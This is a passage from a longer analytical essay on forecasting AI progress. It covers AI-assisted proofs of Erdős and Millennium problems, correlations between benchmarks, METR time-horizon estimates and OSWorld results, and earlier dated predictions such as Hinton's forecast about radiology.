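The best records cover the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left well over a thousand questions, some with cash prizes. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to list them. In August 2026 it listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

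### New proofs and old ones

Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI contributed much, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved. Some of the proofs were years old and had only just been noticed.

People then began to use chatbots on open problems. Scientific American, drawing on a webpage that the mathematician Terence Tao started, reported that AI tools had helped to reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October 2025. In most cases the AI had found a published solution that the site had missed, which is useful to mathematicians but is evidence of an ability to search rather than to prove things.

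People have more than once mistaken an old solution for a new one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, claimed that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On Christmas morning two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced an AI proof of problem 333. Within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had an AI proof of problem 728 for which nobody could find a precedent. Scientific American counted at least two such cases, in which a model had produced an original proof with little human help.

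Whether some other problems count as solved depends on what Erdős meant. He sometimes worded his problems loosely, so a proof can settle the literal statement without answering the question he intended. Tao described problem 728 as solved "in the spirit of the problem", meaning the intent that the website's users had reconstructed. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) found that the nine were formal statements taken from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. One of the other three uses the word "density", which has several meanings. The agent proved the claim under one meaning and disproved it under another, and a third version is still open.

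The most important result of that spring came on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had proposed this limit on how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane in 1946, and most mathematicians had believed it. Tim Gowers of Cambridge wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

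Bloom regards that result, and AI solutions to two other famous Erdős problems, as a watershed. But he says that many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were simple variations on well-known methods. Those problems had stayed open mainly because nobody was working on them, so AI's success with them is weak evidence that it can solve conjectures that experts have worked on for decades.

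### Trials that count the failures

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao warned that "successes are announced and failures are not." If a company tries a thousand problems and announces ten solutions, the public can't tell whether it tried a thousand or twenty. A few organisations have published both numbers:

| Trial | Problems tried | New solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
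| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6 per cent |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Erdős statements | 9 | 2.5 per cent |
| Epoch AI with GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 68 hard Erdős problems | 2 | 3 per cent |
| Epoch AI with four other models, September 2026 | the same 68 | none | 0 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 problems from many fields | 372 groups of results | about 9 per cent |

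DeepMind's January trial also found existing solutions to nine problems. The figures for OpenAI come from International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, and some of them are only partial solutions. Because each team chose its problems differently, the last column is a poor measure of how fast AI has improved.

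Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran the most careful of these trials. From the 652 problems that were open in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI, 2026). It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. It also disproved a third conjecture for $405, which Epoch didn't count because it was over budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

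Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. So a model might find a correct argument but score nothing because it can't write the argument in Lean.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and spent more than $220,000 in total. Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, including the first on Bloom's list, which Erdős posed in 1931. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on those five problems, including all six attempts on one of them, and in none of 172 attempts on 56 others. Its successes would have been more scattered if all 68 problems had been about equally hard for it. A problem was usually either within Astra's ability or far beyond it, although Bloom had thought they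 all looked hard.

Many more problems became solvable within weeks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release.

At the old base rate, a hazard of 0.01 a year, we would expect mathematicians to solve about one of the 68 problems every year and a half, or 0.17 in three months. The number actually solved, in three months or less, was 100 times as high.

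That figure is very rough. It assumes that these problems were being solved at a rate of 0.01 before AI, but that rate comes from conjectures on Wikipedia. Bloom's site had 111 changes before September 2025, or about 67 a year. With roughly 700 problems open, that is nearly 10 per cent a year, although it includes old proofs that were only rediscovered. If the 68 had been getting solved at that pace, AI's speed-up factor would be about 10 instead of 100. The true figure is probably between the two, since Bloom chose problems that had resisted a lot of effort. The speed-up may not last for the 51 that are still open, because the 17 already solved were presumably the ones that suited AI best.

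### Which of the big claims have survived checking

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 are the least certain of its claims. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science, and hundreds of less famous results. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

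Three of OpenAI's 722 papers have been withdrawn, but the true error rate could be higher because the rest have not all been fully checked. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, which are much less likely to be wrong.

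Even with a Lean proof, a person has to check that the statement at the top of the file is the real problem, because Lean confirms only that the code proves that statement. This check can be complicated, as it is for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether, in these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had proved that such a fluid can. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours.

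Three days later the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports, and promised not to rush its review. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match its written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, since Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

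OpenAI's proof also lets an outside force push the fluid. The prize rules allow that, but many people would like to know what happens without one. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic claimed a proof for that case. Nobody can fully check it until the two mathematicians release a file of numerical data.

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day, produced with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and released as 17 million lines of Lean. This claim has the strongest support. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its library certified both the statement and the proof the day after the announcement. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*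 (2026) reports a separate check on his university's computers, which found no errors. Rubinstein has also begun a version for human readers, which is 265 pages long and still relies partly on the Lean code for the central inequality.

### From a speed-up to a date

Let h be a problem's hazard rate without AI and m the speed-up factor, and suppose that both stay constant. The chance of a solution within t years is then

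1 − exp(−m × h × t)

The product m × h × t is the number of solutions we would expect in that time if people could solve the problem repeatedly, and exp(−m × h × t) is the chance of no solution. With a rate of 0.01 per year, a speed-up of 10 and a period of five years, the product is 0.5 and the chance of a solution is 39 per cent.

| Speed-up factor | Chance within 5 years at 0.01 a year | At 0.0059 a year |
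|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI makes no difference) | 4.9 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| 10 | 39 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 46 | 90 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 78 | 98 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 100 | 99 per cent | 95 per cent |

To be 90 per cent sure of a solution within five years, a forecaster needs a speed-up of about 46 times at the higher rate and about 78 times at the lower one. Speed-ups that large would have sounded absurd before 2025, but they have not since the autumn of 2026, at least for problems like those on Bloom's list.

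But the forecaster doesn't know m for her own problem. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, and that the old rate was 0.01 a year. The chance of a solution within five years is the average of 4.9, 39 and 99 per cent, which is about 48 per cent. Her expected speed-up is (1 + 10 + 100)/3, or 37. If she knew the speed-up was 37, the chance would be 84 per cent.

The two answers differ because a very large speed-up raises her forecast barely more than a large one does. A problem that is already 99 per cent likely to be solved can't become much likelier, so raising the top value from 100 to 1,000 would make her expected speed-up nine times as large but add less than half a percentage point to her forecast. The possibility that AI makes no difference has a much larger effect. As long as she gives that a one in three chance, her forecast can't go above 68 per cent, however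 large the speed-up is in the other two cases. To be 95 per cent confident, she would have to give it no more than about a 5 per cent chance.

If five years then pass without a solution, she should suspect that AI can't help much with her problem. The chance that m is 1 rises from 33 to 61 per cent, and the chance that it is 100 falls almost to zero. Her forecast chance of a solution in the next five years drops to about 19 per cent.

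The three equally likely values are made up, but Epoch's repeated attempts suggest that real speed-up factors are spread out similarly, with an enormous gain on a few problems and no visible gain on the rest. Identifying those few took thousands of dollars of attempts on each open problem, and the list changed when the next model arrived.

### What happened to the forecasters' problem

A forecast for 2026 based only on the old base rates would have been badly wrong. Six of the seven Millennium problems were open when the year began. At a hazard rate of 0.01 per year for each problem, the chance that mathematicians would settle two or more that year was about 1 in 690. If the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof both stand, two were settled. A forecaster who had some idea of how quickly AI was improving at mathematics should have used a rate much higher than 0.01.

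She would still have had trouble predicting which problems would be solved. P versus NP benefited just as much from general progress in AI, and it's still open. If she had foreseen that two of the six would be solved in 2026 and then picked one at random, she would have had a one in three chance of being right.

Knowing the mathematics might improve a forecaster's odds. In October OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists accepted the proof in November. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the problem, calls Balaban's programme very complicated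 but thinks that ten Balabans would have completed the proof by the 1990s. He believes that the other half, known as the mass gap, has no such work to build on, and he guesses that it is "pretty far off", though he admits that he may end up sounding foolish. He bases his guess on a specific feature of the problem, which is whether it has an approach that nobody has had the patience to follow through.

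The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, wrote that almost nobody was allowing for the possibility that AI would go through every discipline as it was going through mathematics. That possibility deserves to be taken seriously, but predicting it would need much more support, because mathematics has nearly every condition that lets AI's speed translate into fast progress. A computer can easily check a finished proof, and the work needs no laboratory. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to the proof checker Lean.

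Mathematicians also adopted the tools very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints with an acknowledgement of AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Adoption required very little reorganisation, because a mathematician can start in an afternoon with a subscription.

The problems were also not a random sample, even of mathematics. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have suited language models better than other areas. Companies and hobbyists also chose which problems to try and which results to announce. Epoch's 68 problems avoid this selection because Bloom fixed the list in advance, but most come from the same three areas, and seven concern the same kind of number set.

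Mathematicians disagree about how much has changed. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, says AI is dramatically changing how people do research. He has stopped working on the problems because he no longer sees any point. Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's ability "both new and limited". They add that their benchmark tests solving problems but not finding them, and that finding them is often the harder part of research.

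The Riemann proof divided people in another way. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent certain that it was correct, but he had wanted to know why the hypothesis was true, which nobody can yet explain. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of Chicago wrote "Now the work on RH can begin" and defended Alpöge.

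That disagreement is partly about what a forecaster should count as success. A forecast that the Riemann hypothesis would be correctly proved by the end of 2026 would have been right, but mathematicians still don't understand why the hypothesis is true. Dana has to make the same choice about whales, and she has no equivalent of Lean to check an answer.

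## AI performance measured across domains

Dana's third premise is that AI will improve at whale calls about as fast as it has improved at text. Nobody can test this without a way to score translations of whale calls, but researchers have measured progress on many other kinds of task using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks for comparing AI systems. Models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others too, but AI has improved much faster in some domains than in others.

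### One ability or many?

Epoch AI calculated the correlation between models' ranks on pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories. For comparison, the correlation between a maths test and a coding test would be 0.7 if, out of five models, the one that came third in maths came first in coding and pushed the top two down a place each. These medians suggest that a model's rank in coding is nearly as good a guide to its rank in maths as to its rank on another coding test.

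Some of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, so it supports Dana less strongly than it seems to. Epoch points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. A model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 at maths, coding and nearly everything else, whether or not those skills are related.

Rankings also say nothing about speed. Imagine a company that releases one model a year. Its models' writing skill doubles every four months and their driving skill every 20 months:

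| Model | Writing skill | Driving skill |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Year 3 | 64 | 2.3 |
| Year 4 | 512 | 3.5 |
| Year 5 | 4,096 | 5.3 |

The five models rank in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1, even though writing has improved about 4,000-fold and driving about fivefold.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a few underlying abilities that could account for the scores. The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. It then finds another sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first component held about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even across maths, science and coding, so it looks like general ability.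 (Epoch filled in missing scores from the most similar models, which may make the abilities look more closely linked than they are.)

The next component was only borderline significant. Models scored highly on it if they were good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all versions of Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title.

Epoch offers two explanations for the general component. Models may have a single underlying ability, and raising it improves them at everything. Or they may have many separate abilities that rise together because companies pay to improve all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters for Dana. If there is one ability, language models will get better at whale calls as they improve generally, even if nobody works on whale calls. Otherwise, somebody has to collect whale recordings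 and train a model on them.

Epoch takes Claude's profile as slight evidence that AI performance depends on many separate abilities rather than one general ability, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its 2024 and 2025 models didn't become exceptional at maths as a by-product. Claude has since produced the Riemann proof, which fits either explanation.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed the scores of 19 models on five tests, covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. He then tried to remove the effect of release dates by subtracting each test's average improvement over time, so that he compared each model with the score expected for its release date. The first component's share fell to 77 per cent, so newer models beating older ones does not fully explain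 the common factor. Krakauer's figures are probably higher than Epoch's because all five of his tests are written exams, whereas Epoch included video and computer control.

Krakauer also looked at models released close together. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77 per cent among those from April to September 2024. He thinks companies had begun to specialise. That is plausible, but each group contained only seven models, and his statistical tests didn't confirm a second factor in either group.

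Scores in his data also rose at different rates, by about 9 percentage points a year on the general knowledge test and 34 on competition maths, even though the tests ranked the models similarly. The comparison is rough, since a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another.

In September 2026 researchers extended Epoch's overall index of AI capability to four skills and added people to the comparison. A single scale couldn't fit both people and models, because most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions almost impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. On the four-skill version, the best models had already passed every group of people on scientific knowledge, but they were still below experts on abstract puzzles and on course to match them in 2027. The researchers had only 6 per cent of the possible scores, so they had to add assumptions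 to get a stable answer, and four of their ten runs still placed the human groups differently.

### Rates of progress in different domains

To compare rates, researchers need a unit that means roughly the same thing in every domain. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If a model succeeds at half of the jobs that take a programmer an hour, its time horizon is one hour, even if it finishes them in five minutes.

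METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine benchmarks and estimated how long the time horizon took to double in each domain:

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
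| Tesla's self-driving | not directly comparable | about 20 months |

Progress was exponential or faster in every domain where METR could measure a trend. That is encouraging for Dana, but the longest doubling time was about ten times the shortest.

For some benchmarks METR had only each model's overall score, and had to work out a time horizon from that. It assumed that a model with time horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

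1/(1 + exp(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent. METR used a β of 0.6, the average for its software tasks, which means that doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. It then searched for the h that would produce the model's actual score. (Multiple-choice tests need an extra term for lucky guesses.)

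Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 2, 8 and 32 minutes. A model with an eight-minute time horizon should complete 77, 50 and 23 per cent of them respectively, for an average of 50 per cent. A model that scores only 38 per cent overall has an estimated time horizon of four minutes. These estimates become unreliable at high scores. A score of 89 per cent implies a time horizon of about two hours and 93 per cent implies more than four hours, although the longest task takes people 32 minutes.

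METR tested the method on its own software tasks, for which it had full results, and the estimates were usually accurate to within 25 per cent. The method is less reliable where the true β is far from 0.6. METR is particularly unsure about computer use, for which it had little data.

A time horizon means very little in some domains, such as answering questions about videos, where the length of the video barely affects a model's success. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82 per cent right on videos under two minutes and 67 per cent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If METR had extended that slope to 50 per cent, the model would have had a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that figure would reflect the type of question more than the model's ability.

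METR used a different method for driving, based on volunteers' reports of how far Tesla's system drives before a person has to take over. It converted the distances into time, assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and multiplied the average time by 0.69, which gives the half-life if the hazard rate is constant. If a driver has to take over every 100 minutes on average, the time horizon is 69 minutes.

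Drivers may switch Tesla's system on only where they expect it to work well, which would bias the result. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data METR would need. The 20-month estimate therefore applies only to Tesla's product and may be wrong for self-driving in general. Tesla's system is also a different AI from the language models in METR's other comparisons, so its slow progress isn't evidence that a language model would be slow to learn to drive.

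### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose a target domain is 50 times behind software, roughly where METR put computer use. Reaching the level that software has today takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings. The wait depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Time for a 50-fold improvement |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 11 months |
| 4 months | 1.9 years |
| 6 months | 2.8 years |
| 20 months | 9.4 years |

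A forecaster who made this calculation in late 2026 would predict 2028 with a four-month doubling time and 2036 with a 20-month one. Even if AI is improving exponentially in both domains, using the rate from the wrong one could put her forecast off by eight years.

She needs to know the rate more precisely than the gap. If the gap were 100-fold instead of 40-fold, closing it would take another 1.3 doublings, which would add about five months at the fast rate and just over two years at the slow one.

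The calculation gives the time until AI performance on computer use reaches the present level for software, but the software level will have risen by then. If both double every four months, computer use will always be about two years behind. METR found a lag of about that length.

The 50-fold gap is only an illustration in Dana's case. If translating whale calls did require that much improvement, AI's performance on them would have to double every eight or nine months for her 2030 prediction to be right. That rate is slower than the one measured for software and faster than the one for Tesla, so the measured domains don't settle whether her prediction would come true.

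*Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) reports a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that applies the same approach to chess programs. It would have given AI systems of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days, even though those systems could not have done an hour of office work. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time.

### Computer use a year later

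METR suggested in 2025 that AI time horizons might reach days or weeks within five years, even in domains where AI could then replace people for only seconds or minutes. Later results on computer use provide a partial test of this suggestion.

METR's estimate came partly from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks that take people about two minutes each. The best system completed 42.5 per cent of them in May 2025, and Ho expected the score to pass 85 per cent by the end of that year. In June 2026, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, reported a score of 83.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a company's copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86 per cent on 1 August. By these scores, general-purpose models passed 85 per cent about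 seven months later than Ho expected. Specialised systems may have passed it sooner, since one led the same leaderboard with 90.2 per cent.

If we treat every task as two minutes long, METR's formula gives rough time horizons of about 1.4 minutes for a score of 42.5 per cent and 13 minutes for 83.5 per cent. On these estimates, the time horizon doubled just over three times in 13 months, or about once every four months, which agrees well with METR's finding that computer use was improving about as fast as software. At that pace, the time horizon would reach an eight-hour working day around the start of 2028.

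*OSWORLD 2.0* introduced a benchmark of 108 longer jobs, which take people a median of 1.6 hours. In one job, the AI system has to claim travel expenses by reading the rules, finding receipts in an email account, and matching them to bank records. It also has to notice an email that arrives while it is working and changes the claim. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 per cent of these jobs, compared with 83.5 per cent of the shorter jobs in the old benchmark. A forecaster who looked only at the old benchmark in 2026 might have overestimated how close AI was to replacing an office worker.

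Strict scoring explains part of the difference. A job has about 27 checkpoints on average and, according to Epoch AI, counts as complete only if it passes all of them. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8 per cent. For many purposes the lower, strict score is the relevant one, because an employer may still have to redo an expenses claim that is half right.

If we treat every job in the new benchmark as 1.6 hours long, a score of 20.6 per cent implies a time horizon of about 20 minutes, not far from the 13 minutes implied by the old benchmark, so the two results are more consistent than they look. The results on the longest jobs cast more doubt on the forecast. A model with a time horizon of 13 to 20 minutes should complete roughly one three-hour job in ten, but none of the models that *OSWORLD 2.0* compares by task length finished any job longer than 163 minutes. Few of the jobs are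 that long, so some of this could be chance.

The reasons for failure have also changed. OSWorld reports that more than 75 per cent of 550 failures examined on the original benchmark involved clicking in the wrong place. On the new benchmark, the models operate programs competently but forget instructions, miss information that arrives partway through a task, and guess when they should ask. Someone who correctly identified clicking as the bottleneck in 2024 and predicted that companies would fix it would still have been wrong about when AI could do an afternoon's office work.

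METR's driving estimate is much harder to check. With a 20-month doubling time, Tesla's time horizon wouldn't have doubled between July 2025 and the end of 2026, and volunteers' reports could easily miss a change of that size. The companies have also missed many deadlines for driverless cars, which is evidence that driving takes longer to automate than people expect, but we can't estimate a doubling time from those missed deadlines.

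### How much precision a time horizon has

In January 2026, one of the original study's main authors published a note through METR on common misreadings of time horizons. A time horizon measures how much human work an AI system can replace, but many readers thought it was how long the system could work on its own. They also treated the numbers as more exact than they were. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, or 3.5 doublings. At a four-month doubling time, uncertainty about the model's current ability alone would make a forecast uncertain by 14 months.

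According to the note, time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. The author also warns against delegating every task shorter than the time horizon, because a model that fails half the time is useless for work that has to succeed 98 per cent of the time. But he still stands by the long-run trend in software, where he estimates that time horizons double every six or seven months. That seems reasonable, since an error of a few hours in one model's result hardly changes a slope fitted across seven years of models.

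Extending that slope to tasks that take months is riskier because most projects of that length involve other people, and METR's tasks don't. In a model by the forecasting group AI Futures, mentioned in the note, the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer ranges from 2028 to 2050 depending on one assumption about how much faster than exponential the growth will be.

Even within software, a task's length only partly predicts whether AI can do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50 per cent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. It may therefore succeed every time or never at a particular two-hour job, and a company can't tell which from the 50 per cent average.

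Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily each time a task's length doubles. They found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

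This affects the calculation for computer use, where the time horizon has just risen from about 1.4 minutes to between 13 and 20. Nobody has shown that desktop jobs have the same easy stretch as software tasks, but if they do, some of that rapid progress came from crossing it, and the next tenfold increase will take longer. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that longer tasks, which METR has yet to build, could include new stretches that are unusually easy or hard.

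The rate also depends on how researchers let the models work. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons on a broader set of tasks than METR's, for models that had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. It found a doubling time of 373 days, compared with METR's 182 days for models that could reason and use tools. At those rates, a 50-fold improvement takes 5.8 and 2.8 years respectively. Because the two sets of tasks differ, we can't attribute the whole gap to the missing reasoning. *Think Fast* also found signs that growth rates vary between domains, though its data on individual domains are noisy.

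### Domains that are hard to measure

All these rates come from domains with benchmarks, and those domains are not typical. A benchmark needs tasks that are cheap to run and answers that are easy to mark. AI companies need the same things for training, so AI tends to improve fastest in domains with good benchmarks. METR explains in its January note that it is hard to build an automatically marked test that doesn't overestimate how well models will do on real work.

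Benchmark designers' choice of tasks adds to the bias. According to the note, they mostly pick tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, because a benchmark on which every model scores zero for a decade would be of little use. A forecaster who averages progress across published benchmarks is therefore looking at domains that experts had already judged ready to improve. METR raises the same possibility about its nine benchmarks. It adds that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either.

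Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that AI improves where training data and ways of measuring success are plentiful, and stalls where they are scarce. They examined the 37 benchmarks that companies reported when they released GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Nearly all tested abilities where AI had already made some progress, such as planning and logical reasoning, and very few tested social reasoning or the ability to change strategy when the rules change. The gap is large, though the exact split is debatable because they used GPT-5.2 to sort the benchmarks.

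Mineault and colleagues show how uneven a single model's abilities can be. They asked the leading models of late 2025 for a web page for practising three chess positions, each with a checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but the positions were usually invalid. A person who could program the board would probably have checked the positions. The researchers expected later models to fix this fault, but they argue that it is difficult to predict where the next one will be.

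The shortage of data and scoring matters less if companies decide to fix it. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that developers could keep raising scores on every benchmark by paying for the right training data, and computer use improved quickly once they worked on it. But then when AI solves a problem in a new domain depends partly on when somebody chooses to spend the money, which a forecaster can't infer from a graph of progress in another domain.

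A benchmark for whale translation would need a set of calls with known meanings, and if biologists had those, much of the problem would already be solved. So Dana has no doubling time for her target domain. She could use the one for software or Tesla, but progress on whale translation might be slower than both, since METR's 20 months is only the slowest rate among the few domains anyone has measured.

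## Dated predictions for radiology, driving, medicines and animal communication

Other people have reasoned much as Dana does, in public and long enough ago that we can check their predictions. Since about 2015, when machine learning had become very good at recognising images, scientists and company executives have given dates by which software would outperform radiologists, taxis would drive themselves and disease would end. Others have promised conversations with animals but were vaguer about when.

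### Radiology

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning, the kind of machine learning he had helped to develop, would do better than radiologists within five years. The podcast Data Skeptic quotes him as adding that "it might be ten years". His prediction therefore fell due in 2021 or, in the more cautious version, in late 2026.

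The economist Gans was there and recalls that nobody on the stage objected. He also found the argument compelling, because deep learning had just become very good at recognising images and radiologists interpret images. But he distinguishes Hinton's forecast that software would read scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the software, but to give good career advice he also needed to know what else radiologists do and how many scans doctors would order in future.

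The forecast about software has partly come true. Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that researchers released a model in 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. Knowable Magazine wrote in 2026 that software matches or exceeds radiologists' performance.

That is true of particular tasks. Most of the models are designed to detect one condition in one type of image, so a model that finds lumps in the lungs may miss a broken rib in the same scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60 per cent of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

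Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's scans. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón says AI reads emergency chest and bone X-rays about as well as an ordinary radiologist but worse than a specialist. The ten-year version of Hinton's prediction therefore came true for some common tasks but not for reading scans in general.

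Breast screening had already shown that an improvement in a trial can disappear in a clinic. In trials in the 1990s, doctors read mammograms more accurately with an early kind of detection software. American regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74 per cent of mammograms. But when researchers looked at 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, they found that doctors at the seven clinics with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while a group without prompts caught 68 per cent. Many doctors seemed to assume that a scan was clear if the software hadn't marked anything. The software was far cruder than deep learning, so its failure is weak evidence about how accurate later models would be.

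Hinton's advice turned out much worse than his forecast. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and hospitals can't find enough of them. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so a doctor who ignored Hinton and started in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021, when radiologists were in short supply.

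One reason is that radiologists do more than read scans. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching and advising other doctors. By Amdahl's law, software that read every scan instantly would let each radiologist handle about 56 per cent more scans. Hospitals could then manage with about a third fewer radiologists if the number of scans stayed the same, but would need as many as before if doctors ordered 56 per cent more.

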